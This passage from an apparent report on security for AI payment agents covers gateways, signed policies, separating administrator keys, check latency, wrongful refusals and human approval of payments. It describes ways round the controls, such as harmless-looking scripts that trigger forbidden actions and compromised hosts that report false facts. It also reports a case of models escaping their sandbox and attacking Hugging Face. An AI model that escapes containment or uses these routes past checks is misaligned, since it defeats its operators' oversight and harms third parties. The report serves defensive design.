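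*ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system that enforces rules in the operating system, criticizes existing benchmarks for testing only direct tool calls. Its own test also includes scripts and files that look harmless but trigger a forbidden action when the agent runs them. A gateway that blocks every forbidden tool call on those benchmarks might still miss the same action when a script or file triggers it.

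According to Vuksan, OpenAI models in a July 2026 security evaluation escaped their sandbox through an approved package server and attacked Hugging Face. This is evidence that a single trusted component can leave a sandbox incompletely isolated.

The bank can check a payment however the agent sends it. Surapani and colleagues point out that only the service performing an action can guarantee that requests bypassing earlier checks are refused. The wholesaler could ask its bank to accept payments only to listed accounts and to limit the daily total. Those restrictions would still apply to a script that found the bank token.

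#### When the host lies

A compromised host can report that it is running release 1.4.1 while running something else. It can also send the gateway a false account of what led to a payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* proves that agents follow its policies only if the facts supplied to those policies are accurate.

If an attacker controls only the agent's machine, the gateway's limits still apply. An attacker who controls the gateway's machine can use the bank token directly and write false records, so the bank's own limit may be the only remaining control on payments.

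### When one administrator controls everything

If one IT administrator at the wholesaler approves releases, signs policies, edits the trust file and runs the gateway, that administrator's account is a single point of failure for both controls. An attacker who takes it over can sign a policy with a limit of 10,000 euros, install it and approve a false release. Both controls would accept these changes because the attacker also controls the values they check against.

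Separating the keys and accounts limits what a thief can do with any one of them:

| Stolen access | What the thief could do alone |
|---|---|
| Vendor's signing key | Offer a false release, which the wholesaler would still have to approve |
| Finance department's policy key | Sign looser rules, which the operator would still have to install |
| Release approver's account | Approve a different release, but only one with an accepted signature |
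| Gateway administrator's account | Use the bank token, subject only to the bank's limits |

The gateway account remains the most dangerous one even after this separation, which is another reason to set limits at the bank.

Under the rule that Zhu and Wang apply to approvers, two accounts that the same administrator can reset would count as one, even if they have different names. Similarly, storing two signing keys on the same server would do little to protect either key from someone who breaks into the server.

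Separation has disadvantages, especially for a small company. If the only person who can sign policies is on vacation, the wholesaler may be unable to publish a stricter rule. Adding keys also makes it more likely that someone will lose one. A company with two suitable employees could have one sign policies while the other runs the gateway. Each could also be allowed to stop payments without the other's approval, because an unnecessary stop is usually easier to reverse than a fraudulent payment.

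None of these studies measured how much having separate administrators reduces losses. The case for it rests on tracing what an attacker could do with each stolen account, and that case is weaker if employees share passwords to avoid delays.

### Delay, wrongful refusals and added work

The checks added little delay in the available measurements. WebAgents' checks before execution took less than 0.2% of total running time for the meeting planner and literature review, and up to 2.6% for the airline package. The monitor by Hossain and colleagues added a median of 24 milliseconds per check. Surapani and colleagues warn that a full policy decision may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per decision, an agent making 300 tool calls would take 30 seconds longer. That would matter more to someone waiting for an answer than to the wholesaler's accounts department.

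Refusing an action can add more delay than checking it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that after the system blocked an action, agents made additional model calls while looking for another way to complete the task.

Wrongful refusals are harder to assess because, according to Surapani and colleagues, studies almost always leave them out. A gateway that refused everything would score perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks. For each model in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the gate stopped four of 120 harmless tasks from finishing. At that rate, it would stop about two of 60 legitimate payments at the wholesaler. When the monitor in the experiment received incomplete records and the gate blocked every uncertain action, only 77% of harmless tasks finished.

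WebAgents refused none of its harmless test cases, but Fenoglio and colleagues caution that this does not rule out wrongful refusals of other tasks. Adding rules can also create unexpected refusals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a system that combines suspicion scores from many policies, so several low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. The paper says that organizations still lack tools to manage this problem.

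Having a person review uncertain payments reduces automatic refusals, but it takes time and introduces other mistakes. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests. With only a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With a summary that connected the action to earlier steps, they approved 24% but took 33 seconds. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%.

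Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain list of the same events reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, and the study was too small to show that the summary was better than the list. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, so a finance manager who rarely sees a false invoice might pay less attention than the participants did.

At 33 seconds each, reviewing 60 payments would take the finance manager 33 minutes a day. The gateway could reduce this by sending only some payments for review, such as the first payment to a supplier or one that does not match its order.
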